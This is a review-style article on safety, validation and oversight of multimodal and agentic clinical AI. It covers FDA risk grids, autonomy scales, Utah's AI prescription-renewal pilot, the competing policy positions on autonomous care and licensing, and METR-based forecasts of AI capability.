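# Clinical AI as it becomes multimodal and agentic: safety, validation and oversight

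## What clinical AI does today and what multimodal and agentic systems add

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to inform, direct or carry out patient care. Examples include a program that flags a possible bleed on a head scan and one that answers a patient's question about a rash. Software for billing or appointment scheduling is not clinical AI, even when it runs on the same models. For most of its history, clinical AI has taken in one kind of data and produced one kind of answer, and a clinician has decided what to do about it. Developers are now building systems that take in text, images and signals together, work through several steps, and sometimes write to the medical record or talk with the patient. People disagree about how much these systems should do before a clinician approves it, and about what their makers should have to prove first.

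### Five steps of capability

Single-task predictors are the most established kind of clinical AI. On a hospital ward, for example, such software might take each patient's pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values every hour and estimate the chance that the patient will deteriorate within a day. Early predictors used variables that developers picked by hand. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on nearly raw data, removed much of that work and allowed predictors to use scans and heart tracings. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that each network still had a single clinical objective. They add that machine learning has not consistently beaten well-specified statistical models, particularly in small or poorly validated studies.

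Text-generating assistants are built on foundation models, large models that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. A physician can paste in a week of notes and ask the same model for a discharge summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a letter in plain language. These assistants are called generative AI because they produce new text, and they can give different answers to the same question. Baydili and colleagues describe their usual weaknesses as fluent text that contains unsupported statements, answers that change with the prompt, and little indication of where a statement came from or how far to trust it. A hospital can find a predictor's errors by comparing its numbers with what happened to patients, but an allergy missing from an otherwise good summary is harder to find.

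A multimodal system takes in more than one kind of data. In radiology, it might draft a report from today's chest X-ray, last year's film and the referring doctor's note about a fever. This is appealing because clinicians combine such sources all the time, but each source is difficult to process in its own way. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes these difficulties. A digital pathology slide can hold billions of pixels, so software surveys a coarse overview and then zooms in on suspicious regions. A CT scan is a volume, so software has to recognise that marks on neighbouring slices belong to one lesion. Old notes can matter most as a sequence, such as forgetfulness ten years ago, getting lost five years ago and apathy two years ago, each in a different department's records. Baydili and colleagues set the sensible standard that combining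 sources should add something to the best single test and still perform well when one source is missing.

An agent pursues a goal over several steps, choosing tools or actions and adjusting to what it observes. *From chat to act*, a paper on AI in rheumatology, gives the example of a new patient with suspected giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness and is treated with steroids. Without human intervention, the agent would fetch the latest blood marker of inflammation, search the record for reasons to avoid steroids and book an ultrasound slot. The agent may use the same model that drafts X-ray reports. In *Agentic AI in medicine*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) distinguish a foundation model, which understands language and interprets images, from an agentic system, which organises those abilities into a workflow that also calls other software, retrieves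 records and guidelines, and revises its results.

In *Nature* in 2023, Michael Moor and colleagues proposed the most ambitious step, generalist medical AI. This would be a single model that accepts almost any mix of medical data and takes on new tasks without retraining when a clinician describes them in ordinary words. In one of their examples, the model follows the video feed in an operating theatre, warns the team about a skipped step and looks up the literature on unusual anatomy. Developments since then look more like combining existing capabilities. Baydili and colleagues describe prediction, generation, multimodal input and goal-directed action as converging within the same clinical systems, with none replacing the others. A modern agent may well use a conventional risk predictor as one of its tools.

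Regulated products lag behind this list. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that no medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, mentions an apparent exception, UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in December 2025. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, describes UpDoc as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol. Regulated products are also only some of those in use. Some clinical documentation and patient outreach tools may fall outside the FDA's authority over devices, according to the law firm Hall Render's summary, *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

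### How an agent works

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a medical agent by six functions: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use, and reflection on the results of its actions. The agent runs these functions in a loop. It never observes the patient's underlying condition directly, so it estimates that condition from images, old reports and the output of its tools. It then picks an action, observes the result and updates the estimate. The technical term for this is a sequential decision process under partial observability.

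In an invented example of the loop, a 64-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes takes metformin tablets and a nightly injection of basal (long-acting background) insulin. Her glucose meter sends its readings to the clinic. Her doctor has given the agent the goal of keeping her morning glucose between 80 and 130 milligrams per decilitre without dangerous lows.

Over a month, her average morning glucose reading climbs from 128 to 171. A simple alarm would only alert the doctor, but the agent makes a plan. The likely remedy is more metformin, but the agent first needs to know whether she has missed doses, whether a new drug could be raising her glucose, and how well her kidneys work. It then makes its tool calls, querying the medical record for her medications and lab results and messaging her phone to ask about missed doses. The observations show no missed doses and no new drugs, but her kidney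 function has dropped by more than a third since the last test. Because the kidneys clear metformin, raising the dose is now a bad idea.

So the agent revises its plan. It drops the metformin increase, flags her current metformin dose for the doctor, and chooses two extra units of basal insulin. The increase is small because weak kidneys also clear insulin slowly, which makes low blood sugar more likely. The agent enters the new dose, orders a repeat kidney test, and schedules a review of the meter readings in three days, when it will repeat the process with the new data.

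A language model is only one part of an agent. A model that only answers a single question about metformin is not an agent. Xu and colleagues use this distinction to decide what to include in their survey. They consider the design of the whole system and exclude work that only prompts a general-purpose model with a medical question.

### Capability, autonomy and the word "agentic"

In the glucose case, the clinic still has to decide who approves the insulin. It could have the agent only write a suggestion, prepare both orders for the doctor to approve, or place them and tell the doctor afterwards. The software is equally capable in every version, but its autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person approving the action, differs.

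*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns this distinction into two five-level scales, one for what an agent can technically do and one for what an organisation allows it to do. Its authors work at ExxonMobil and their worked example is a data-engineering agent, so the paper offers no clinical evidence, but the idea applies well to clinical AI. The organisation chooses a permitted level within the agent's capability, based on the possible harm, whether someone can reverse the action, and who will answer for it. The paper compares the agent to an employee who is fully able to do a task but still needs approval first, as a doctor in training does.

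Reversibility matters a lot in the glucose case. The clinic can cancel a kidney test until someone draws the blood, but basal insulin acts for about a day once the patient has injected it. A clinic could therefore reasonably let an agent order tests on its own but require a signature for every dose change, so the same agent may have a different degree of autonomy for each task.

Researchers use the word "agentic" for different properties. Fan and colleagues found that some studies stress autonomy, while others stress tool use, memory or several models working together. Their review provisionally counts 557 studies as agentic. To be included, a system had to perform a multi-step task towards a goal and show at least one mechanism from a list, such as planning, using an outside tool or keeping a memory between steps. Xu and colleagues likewise accept any one of four properties. Under rules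 this broad, a program that follows a fixed script and remembers its last step can qualify.

Far fewer sources and systems count as agentic under stricter criteria. *Ethical Risks of Medical AI Agents and a Governance Framework* classed only 12 of its 58 sources as core evidence on agents. Another 24 were borderline, many of them about chatbots and similar tools, and the rest concerned policy, law or ethics. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports that most of the systems it reviewed either carry out a task that a human specified or are borderline cases of software choosing its own subtasks. Calling a product "agentic" is therefore a poor guide to what it does. A better test is whether the software chooses its next step based on the result of the previous one.

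### The FDA's two-axis grid

On August 18, 2026, the FDA released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that offers a shared vocabulary for risk and suggests ideas on testing and monitoring. The agency stresses that it is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper's risk grid sorts generative AI functions by what they do and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Both criteria make sense for any clinical AI.

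The first axis is the activity. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions along it:

- Non-directive information, such as a risk score for a future cardiovascular event.
- Action-directing information, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a clinician's supervision.
- Fully autonomous action.

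"Action" includes assigning a diagnosis, prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders. The other axis runs from limited to severe consequences. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. In her view, as a function becomes more independent, oversight shrinks and a wrong output becomes more likely to do harm.

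The FDA's examples, which Innolitics sets out, show how the axes interact. Answering a question about hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy ranks low, because a wrong answer usually means a few extra days of itching. Answering whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust basal insulin, ranks high, even though the software only supplies information. Among actions, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting the orders for a clot-dissolving drug in stroke. Both functions are equally independent, but a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient whose stroke is a bleed, while a needless course of antibiotics rarely kills.

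The diabetes agent therefore starts in a high row, where a mistake could be serious even before the agent acts. Giving it permission to change the dose moves it along the activity axis within that row.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the grid does not help a developer work out whether a function is a medical device, and that its relation to the three existing US device classes is unclear. The grid is useful for describing functions, but it does not yet specify what a developer has to submit.

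### Patients, disclaimers and drifting conversations

The risk of an output can depend on who receives it. *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains that the FDA is considering whether functions for patients carry more risk than functions for professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. A diabetes nurse would probably check a suggestion of twenty extra units of insulin, but a newly diagnosed patient might inject them. The agency raises a similar question about generalists using a tool in a specialist's field. Crowell & Moring report that the agency may also rank measurement and signal-processing functions as higher risk, even though these functions don't direct any action, because users often have no independent way to check the result.

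Many consumer health tools close their answers with a line such as "talk to your doctor". Hall Render reports that the FDA, in a discussion paper, takes the view that such a line may not make an action-directing output any less directive. The reasoning is that an output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific, personal and action-oriented, even if it avoids words like "should" and "recommend". Suppose a chatbot writes: "Pain like yours, spreading to the left arm in a man of your age, is how heart attacks often begin, and emergency departments treat them around the clock." That sends the reader to hospital. If it writes instead that the pain sounds muscular, it keeps him at home, and a closing line about seeing a doctor does little to help him in the middle of the night, when he can't easily see one.

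Conversations are harder to evaluate than one-off answers because a chat can open with general facts about chest pain and, ten messages later, amount to an instruction. The FDA is therefore considering evaluating such tools over realistic conversations. It also counts as errors both escalating too little to a human clinician, which delays care, and escalating too much, which causes unnecessary visits and anxiety and, over time, erodes trust in the tool.

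### What the published autonomy scales count

Researchers have proposed numbered autonomy scales for medical agents, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. Zhu and colleagues define three levels by the clinician's role. At Level 1, the clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, the agent breaks up the task and uses tools, and the clinician reviews the output before any clinical action. At Level 3, the agent runs the whole workflow and calls a person only for exceptions. They judge that no current system fully achieves Level 3. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* uses a scale by Gao and colleagues, which runs from 0 to 3 and is based on what the software decides for itself. At Level 0 it decides nothing, at Level 1 how to execute a given task, at Level 2 which subtasks and tools a case needs, and at Level 3 new hypotheses or methods.

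Other scales use different criteria. Zheng and colleagues summarise a scheme by Feng, McDonald and Zhang that ranks systems by the role left to the user, from operator down to observer. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* considers who has the authority to decide, what oversight applies, and how wide a range of work the system may handle. *The legal dilemma of medical artificial intelligence in China* combines decision autonomy with the effect on the doctor–patient relationship, because it is about what physicians must tell their patients.

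The diabetes agent shows how three of these scales differ. If the doctor must approve each order, the agent is at Level 2 on Zhu and colleagues' scale, Level 2 on Gao and colleagues' scale, and the third of the five permitted levels on Zheng and colleagues' scale. If only the approval step is removed, the agent moves towards Level 3 on the Zhu scale and up to the fourth permitted level on the Zheng scale. It stays at Level 2 on the Gao scale because approval is not one of its criteria.

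"A Level 2 agent" thus means very little unless the scale is named. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, proposes reporting autonomy on four dimensions: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend; how far the workflow runs without input; and who sets goals, approves, overrides and is responsible for the result. This takes longer to write down but gives more information. The FDA's grid describes autonomy less precisely, but it includes the severity of a mistake, which neither the Zhu scale nor the Gao scale counts.

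Each step in capability brings a safety question of its own, and the questions from the steps before it stay open.

| Step | Example | New safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Single-task predictor | Hourly deterioration score on a ward | Does it stay accurate for patients and hospitals unlike those in its training data? |
| Text-generating assistant | Draft discharge summary | Can the reader spot an invented or missing statement in fluent text? |
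| Multimodal system | Report drafted from X-ray, old film and referral note | Does the answer really depend on the image, or could the text alone have produced it? |
| Agent | Insulin change and follow-up test | Will anything stop an early mistake before later steps build on it, and can a clinician undo the result? |
| Generalist system (proposed) | Live assistance in an operating theatre | How can anyone test a system for tasks that nobody listed in advance? |

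## Three views on how much clinical AI should do alone

Nearly all participants in the debate over autonomy in clinical AI expect software to take over some clinical work, and nearly all want closer oversight where a mistake could do more harm. They disagree about whether software should be allowed to make a consequential decision, such as renewing a prescription or raising an insulin dose, before a clinician has looked at the case.

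Much of the American argument is about a small programme in Utah. In January 2026, the state waived some of its rules so that Doctronic, a company that markets its software as an AI doctor, could renew existing prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the software issues it. In the third, physicians check only a random sample. Most of the dispute is about the third phase, although Utah's Medical Licensing Board wanted to suspend the programme during the first.

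### Allow autonomous care sooner and learn from use

Amy Gleason, who advises the US health secretary on AI, has a personal reason to be enthusiastic about its use in medicine. Her daughter had lived with an autoimmune disorder for more than ten years when she uploaded 16 years of medical records to ChatGPT. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*, ChatGPT named a different disease from the one her doctors had diagnosed, and that got her into a clinical trial. One case can't show how often a chatbot is right where doctors were wrong. Gleason sees her daughter's experience as part of a change already under way, and says administration officials are working on a way to regulate independent AI doctors. She compares this to the decades in which self-driving cars moved from test tracks to city streets. Mehmet Oz, who runs Medicare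 and Medicaid, said in March that his agency was discussing AI agents for every beneficiary by the end of the year, because rural areas lack doctors.

The case for letting clinical AI do more alone rests mainly on the shortage of doctors. Empirical Health's *The government wants AI doctors*, a blog post by a company that develops health AI, collects the usual figures. The Association of American Medical Colleges projects a US shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036. About 71 million Americans live in areas officially short of primary care. No cardiologist practises in 46% of counties, and the average round trip to the nearest one is 87 miles. According to a 2023 study, a primary care physician with 2,500 patients would need 27 hours a day to give them all the care that guidelines recommend. Training each new doctor takes about a decade.

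These figures are better evidence that a shortage exists than of its size, because the top of the projected range is more than six times the bottom. In *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk*, Doctronic's founders, Pavelle and Oskowitz (2026), give a shortfall of 120,000 by 2030, well above that range, without citing a source. Empirical Health also reports that 38% of Americans delayed or skipped care in 2024 because of cost, and that 42% of those people got worse. Cost is a separate barrier from the shortage, since a patient who can't afford a doctor gains little from having one nearby. Pavelle and Oskowitz think software can lower both barriers, because an AI consultation that costs a few dollars today should cost pennies in a few years.

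They also argue that critics should compare AI with the care people get now, since neither software nor doctors will ever be perfect. Under current care, some people run out of tablets because nobody renewed their prescription in time. High blood pressure is probably the best example. About 120 million American adults have it, according to *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) from PHTI, a US institute that assesses health technology. Good, cheap drugs have long existed, yet only one patient in four has the condition under control. A system that controlled it in half of its patients would double that rate, and a regulator who rejected the system over dosing errors would have to explain why those errors mattered more than the patients left uncontrolled.

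The Cicero Institute, a think tank funded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale, has turned this reasoning into a model law for US states. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) argues that waiting times and provider shortages already harm patients, and that delay is a choice to let the harm continue. It also argues that patients will use AI whatever legislators do, so a state can only choose whether they do so inside or outside the health system. Under the act, a state could license a company as a health care provider. The company would carry malpractice insurance, tell patients when AI is treating them and respect their right to human review. New services could start with a two-year provisional licence under state supervision, and the state would have to decide on each complete application within 90 days. The act also presumes that an AI service is authorised unless someone identifies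 a specific risk. This is the most important clause because it sets the default for regulators when nobody yet has good evidence.

Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, goes further. In August 2026 he, his son Neal, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler published an essay in *JAMA* challenging the assumption that a doctor's review makes AI safer. According to *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026), they argue that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors at a task, a doctor who overrides it will replace right answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some real-world medical tasks by 2030, "maybe many", but concede that most of the supporting studies used simulated patients. *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026) reports that the cardiologist Eric Topol called the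 claim unproven for that reason. Emanuel responds that without rules on liability and payment, nobody can run enough real-world studies to settle it.

Medicare's ACCESS model, which began in July 2026 and is due to run for ten years, covers conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, back and joint pain, and depression. Participating organisations receive a recurring payment for each patient they manage, instead of a fee for each visit, and the amount depends on whether measures such as blood pressure improve. Empirical Health puts the payments at $200 to $400 and concludes that nobody can run the service on human labour alone. If an hour of a physician's time cost $200, for example, a $300 payment would cover 90 minutes and nothing else. ACCESS therefore rewards organisations for needing fewer clinician hours per patient, though it doesn't give software permission to treat anyone.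 Because payment depends on routine measurements, a rare serious error may hardly affect what an organisation receives.

Several of these people would profit from being right. Lonsdale is also a main funder of Certuma, a start-up that wants the first FDA approval for an independent AI physician. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company in which his father has invested. Jewett reports in *US health officials move quickly to deploy medical AI despite concerns* that some federal health officials worry about the influence of such investors and about thin evidence of safety.

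### A clinician must answer for each consequential decision

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' organisation, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" because it wants AI to assist doctors' judgement, never replace it. Its chief executive, John Whyte, defended that position in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the week the *JAMA* essay came out. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. He also questioned whether performing a diagnostic test counts as practising medicine. In his view, a doctor's work also includes weighing what the test means for the particular patient, so a system could beat doctors at every task in the *JAMA* essay and still not do their whole job.

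Prescription renewals, which look like the least demanding thing a doctor does, are the clearest example of this view. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on April 20 asking it to suspend the Doctronic programme immediately. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants. They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a fresh look at the patient to check whether the dose still fits, whether side effects or new drug interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. Without that, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

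The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists, related specialists and medical students, wrote to the board in June that a renewal may also depend on recent symptoms, overdue laboratory tests, other illnesses, missed doses, and a change in what the patient wants from treatment. Sometimes a refill request is the first chance anyone has to notice that a condition is getting worse.

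A hypothetical patient has taken the same blood pressure tablet for six years. Since his last appointment he has lost 15 kilograms and started taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. He may now need a lower dose of the tablet, which would explain why he feels dizzy when he stands up. The ibuprofen can harm his kidneys, especially when taken with some blood pressure drugs, and it isn't on his prescription record because he buys it at the supermarket. A doctor who renews the tablet after a proper review has a good chance of finding all this, unlike one who clicks "approve" between appointments.

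That last possibility is a weak point in the board's case, because the letter describes what a renewal should involve but gives no figures on how often busy practices do it. Utah replied the next day that Doctronic's software must check for side effects, interactions and allergies, ask whether the drug still works, and pass complicated cases to a physician. The software can't start new drugs, change treatment or renew controlled substances. The state refused to suspend the programme because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later backed the board.

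The physicians have a better argument about how the software would identify complicated cases. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, compare a clinician who monitors an agent and steps in only for exceptions to a school principal who learns of trouble only when a pupil turns up at the office. The agent has to recognise its own limits and refer the case, and Goodman and Morgan consider current AI much worse at that than at passing exams. In the invented case, the software may ask about new medicines, and the patient may not think of ibuprofen as one. If the software then records "no new medicines", it has no reason to involve a doctor, and random sampling will probably miss the case too.

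For the same reason, the American College of Physicians doesn't accept agreement between software and reviewing doctors as proof of safety. Utah has reported high agreement so far, but a reviewer who sees only what the software gathered can miss the same problems it missed. The college wants independent, peer-reviewed studies of missed problems, medication errors and unequal effects across patient groups. It opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" such evidence exists, and wants physician oversight even then.

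The other reason for this view is accountability. A licensed doctor who makes a bad decision can face the patient, a lawsuit and a licensing board. The college considers it unclear who would be accountable when software renews the wrong drug. This concern would apply even if software made fewer mistakes than doctors.

Agents can still do a lot under this view. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes an agent that follows a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that needs regular blood tests. It would track the results, look for the cause of any change, and alert the clinic with an urgency that matches the danger. This preparation takes up most of the time, but a clinician would still have to approve any change of dose.

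The American Medical Association's requests to regulators are more flexible than Whyte's remarks might suggest. In 2026, the association asked the FDA for risk-based oversight of generative AI that protects patients and still supports responsible innovation. Such oversight can be light for low-risk functions, so the request is compatible with the FDA's grid of activities and consequences. In a statement to the Senate health committee, the association also asked for physicians to be full partners from design to deployment. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities* reports that the association warned the senators about fragmented or duplicate rules, a complaint AI companies share.

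Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, is a problem for this view. The American College of Physicians itself cites it as a reason for caution about AI. But it also makes review by a doctor a weaker safeguard, since a doctor who accepts whatever the software proposes adds very little safety.

### Let autonomy grow in stages, as doctors earn a licence

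The third group wants software to qualify for independent work through a process similar to the one for doctors, who pass national exams and work under supervision for years before practising alone within a specialty. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, accept the shortage argument. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Alon Bergman explained that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but the number of clinicians limits the gain and a heavier load may burn them out. He concludes that only systems that handle a defined part of care largely by themselves can close a gap of tens of thousands of physicians.

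Pavelle and Oskowitz of Doctronic say that their telehealth clinic, where AI interviews the patient and a physician then holds the video call, runs six to seven times as efficiently as a traditional practice. This is the company's claim about itself, and it has no published method. If the figure held up elsewhere, supervised AI could relieve much more of the shortage than Bergman expects.

For the first stage of the proposed licence, Bergman would require a system to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty exams. Eric Bressman, an internist at the same university who also advocates licensing, argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (2026) that passing a board-style test no longer means much, because models can excel at test questions and still invent facts, agree too readily with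 the user, or answer the same case differently on different days. He wants tests aimed at those failures. Bressman has the stronger position. AI systems have already passed medical licensing exams, so Bergman's first stage would screen out few of the leading models.

The next stage is supervised practice, much like a residency. Bergman would have the system work in the clinic that wants to use it, with clinicians reviewing its cases until it has performed adequately on a set number of patients. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) would hold the pilot in nationally accredited centres with experience in AI. Specialised centres would probably test more rigorously, but a rural clinic's patients may differ from theirs. Bergman therefore insists that every health system also check performance on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which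 predicts life-threatening reactions to infection, to show that a vendor's good results may not carry over to a new hospital.

A system that passes would receive a licence for a limited scope. The licence would name the approved functions, the patients, and the degree of autonomy for each function, as Penn LDI sets out in a comparison of human and AI licensing. The diabetes agent from the previous section might be allowed to order kidney tests on its own and to raise basal insulin by up to two units in adults with type 2 diabetes. It would need a doctor's signature for a larger increase, and it couldn't treat pregnant patients. A hospital could narrow the scope further, as it can with a surgeon's privileges.

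The licence would expire, and Bergman proposes renewing it every one or two years, with monitoring in between. Bressman and colleagues would retest the system each year with updated tests and have a board review its clinical results. They also propose public reporting, in which a board would receive complaints and could put a system on probation, order the developer to fix it, or suspend the licence. A public database would list disciplined models and the plans to correct them, so one hospital could find out that another had switched a system off and why.

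Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight in the health department, funded by developers' fees and issuing certificates that bind the states. Bressman and colleagues would instead divide the work, with the FDA assessing products before release, state medical boards handling discipline, and a federal body keeping the standards consistent. They support this with the history of medical licensing, which spread in the late nineteenth century in response to a market of unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910, the Flexner Report exposed how much medical schools differed in quality, and the reforms that followed gave the profession common training standards.

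Utah's programme also proceeds in stages, and the state says it won't move to the next stage until the current one has shown consistent safety. Bressman still calls Utah's approach haphazard. He objects that companies propose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and promise to study performance later.

Support for licensing therefore doesn't show which view someone holds. The Cicero Institute's model law also licenses AI, and GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions* reports that companies with agentic health products are lobbying for a national licence because state-by-state approval slows them down. Cicero's law makes entry quick and presumes that a service may operate, while Bergman's proposal would make the developer demonstrate competence first. Emanuel co-wrote both the licensing proposal and the essay with the Khoslas,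 which is consistent if he sees licensing as a way to reach autonomous care. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, is also hard to place. According to Doctronic's founders, he would let AI renew his own cholesterol drug, yet he told The Washington Post, in the story that The Spokesman-Review republished, that misplaced trust in AI will probably kill people at some point.

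### Can software hold a doctor's licence?

The main objection to licensing is that an exam is much weaker evidence about software than about a person. A doctor will have much the same knowledge and habits a month after passing her exams, but a developer can replace a model overnight. The product may also depend on parts from several companies. Penn LDI gives the example of one company that builds the foundation model, another that adapts it and others that supply plug-ins. The company holding the licence might not know when one of its suppliers makes a change. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related worry about "scope creep" in Utah from Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy scholar. She expects that vendors may be able to make large changes to a system after approval with less scrutiny than it faced at first.

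Software also makes different mistakes than people do. Exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can explain how kidney disease affects insulin will almost certainly not make up a laboratory result, but a model might do both in the same conversation. A doctor's mistaken belief about a drug puts her own patients at risk, while a faulty model can repeat the same error on the same day in every clinic that uses it.

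Supporters of licensing reply that their proposal always included more than the entrance exam. Supervised practice should expose errors that test questions miss, and yearly testing, complaints and suspension should deal with later decline. Bressman and colleagues consider this better suited to a changing, general-purpose product than the existing FDA process, which suits a fixed device with one narrow task. Supporters could also make more of the fact that a regulator could run 5,000 practice cases on each new version of a model before patients encounter it, which would be impossible to require of a doctor every time she reads a new guideline.

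This answers the objection only if the licence covers one version of the system and lapses when any important part changes. A yearly test, as Bressman and colleagues propose, could leave a faulty update in use for months. The exam is easy to rerun, but repeating the supervised period is slow, and developers who update every few weeks could never finish it. Supporters would need a rule for which changes require new supervised cases and which require only new tests. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* finds a similar gap in existing frameworks, which don't define how human oversight should change as autonomy grows.

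Giving AI autonomy in stages also has support outside the licensing debate. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* recommends that kidney clinics start agents in advisory and coordinating roles and later allow limited, well-defined actions. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA also borrows the idea of testing competence in its August 2026 discussion paper.

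### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreements are about facts, and studies could in principle settle them:

- Does a clinician's review improve the decisions of an accurate system? Khosla and his co-authors expect it to make them worse. The AMA and the Utah board rely on it to catch errors, and licensing relies on it during the supervised stage.
- Can an agent tell when a case is beyond it? Autonomous care with occasional checks depends on this, and so does a limited licence.
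- How good is the care people get now? The first view compares AI with missed renewals and uncontrolled blood pressure, the second with a careful review by a doctor. Emanuel admits that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose patients.
- How much of the shortage can supervised AI relieve? If Doctronic's figures for its own clinic are typical, the need for autonomy is less urgent than either Doctronic or Bergman claims.
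- Do exams and a supervised period predict how a system will perform later, with other patients and after updates?

Others are about values, and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts:

- Who should carry the burden of proof while evidence is missing? Cicero would allow a service unless someone identifies a specific risk. The American College of Physicians would keep physician sign-off until independent studies show that autonomous use is safe, and the licensing camp would make developers prove competence at each stage.
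- Does a death from a machine's error count for more than a death from delay? Emanuel expects the public to forgive human errors more readily. A regulator could treat that as a prejudice to overcome or as a legitimate preference.
- Should a person answer for every consequential decision, even if this makes care slower or slightly less accurate? Physicians' organisations come closest to saying yes. Doctronic's founders reject it as a general rule, and the licensing proposals would let an institution or a developer answer for some decisions.

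## How fast clinical AI is expected to become more general

The dispute over autonomy is more urgent if software will soon be able to do most of a doctor's work. Published forecasts range from a few years away to the middle of the century, partly because the forecasters are predicting different things. Some extrapolate test results, some give their judgement about AI in general, and government agencies and companies announce dates they hope to meet. Very few forecasters predict when a regulator or hospital will let a system make a particular clinical decision alone.

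### Extrapolating from software tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, although the model itself may need only minutes.

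GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, reached 214 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. In the January 2026 table, horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In May, the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter horizon, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. The recent estimates, which show the fastest growth, are also the least certain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and in March fixed a modelling problem that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth.

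If the horizon is 16 hours now and doubles every four months, it would reach 128 hours, or about three working weeks, in a year. But task length isn't the main obstacle in medicine. A medical consultation often lasts 15 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, yet nobody concluded that it could run a clinic.

Reliability is a bigger difference between software and clinical work. A programmer can test a model's code and throw away a failed attempt, so a 50% success rate can be useful. A clinic can't take back an insulin dose that a patient has already injected. Software tasks of this kind also usually come with the necessary information and a clear way to score the result. A clinic may never hear about the ibuprofen in the previous section's example, and the harm might take months to show up. Chronic care is also long in a different way from a three-week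 programming project. A heart failure patient may need ten minutes of attention a month for years, from someone who notices when something has changed.

METR's trend is still good evidence that agents are improving at the software side of clinical work, such as searching a long patient record or using several programs in turn. It is much weaker evidence about when they will be able to judge whether a patient is getting worse.

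### What the forecasters were asked

No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a median date for when clinicians or forecasters expect AI to diagnose or prescribe without a clinician's approval. The closest substitutes are surveys about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and their results depend heavily on how they define AGI.

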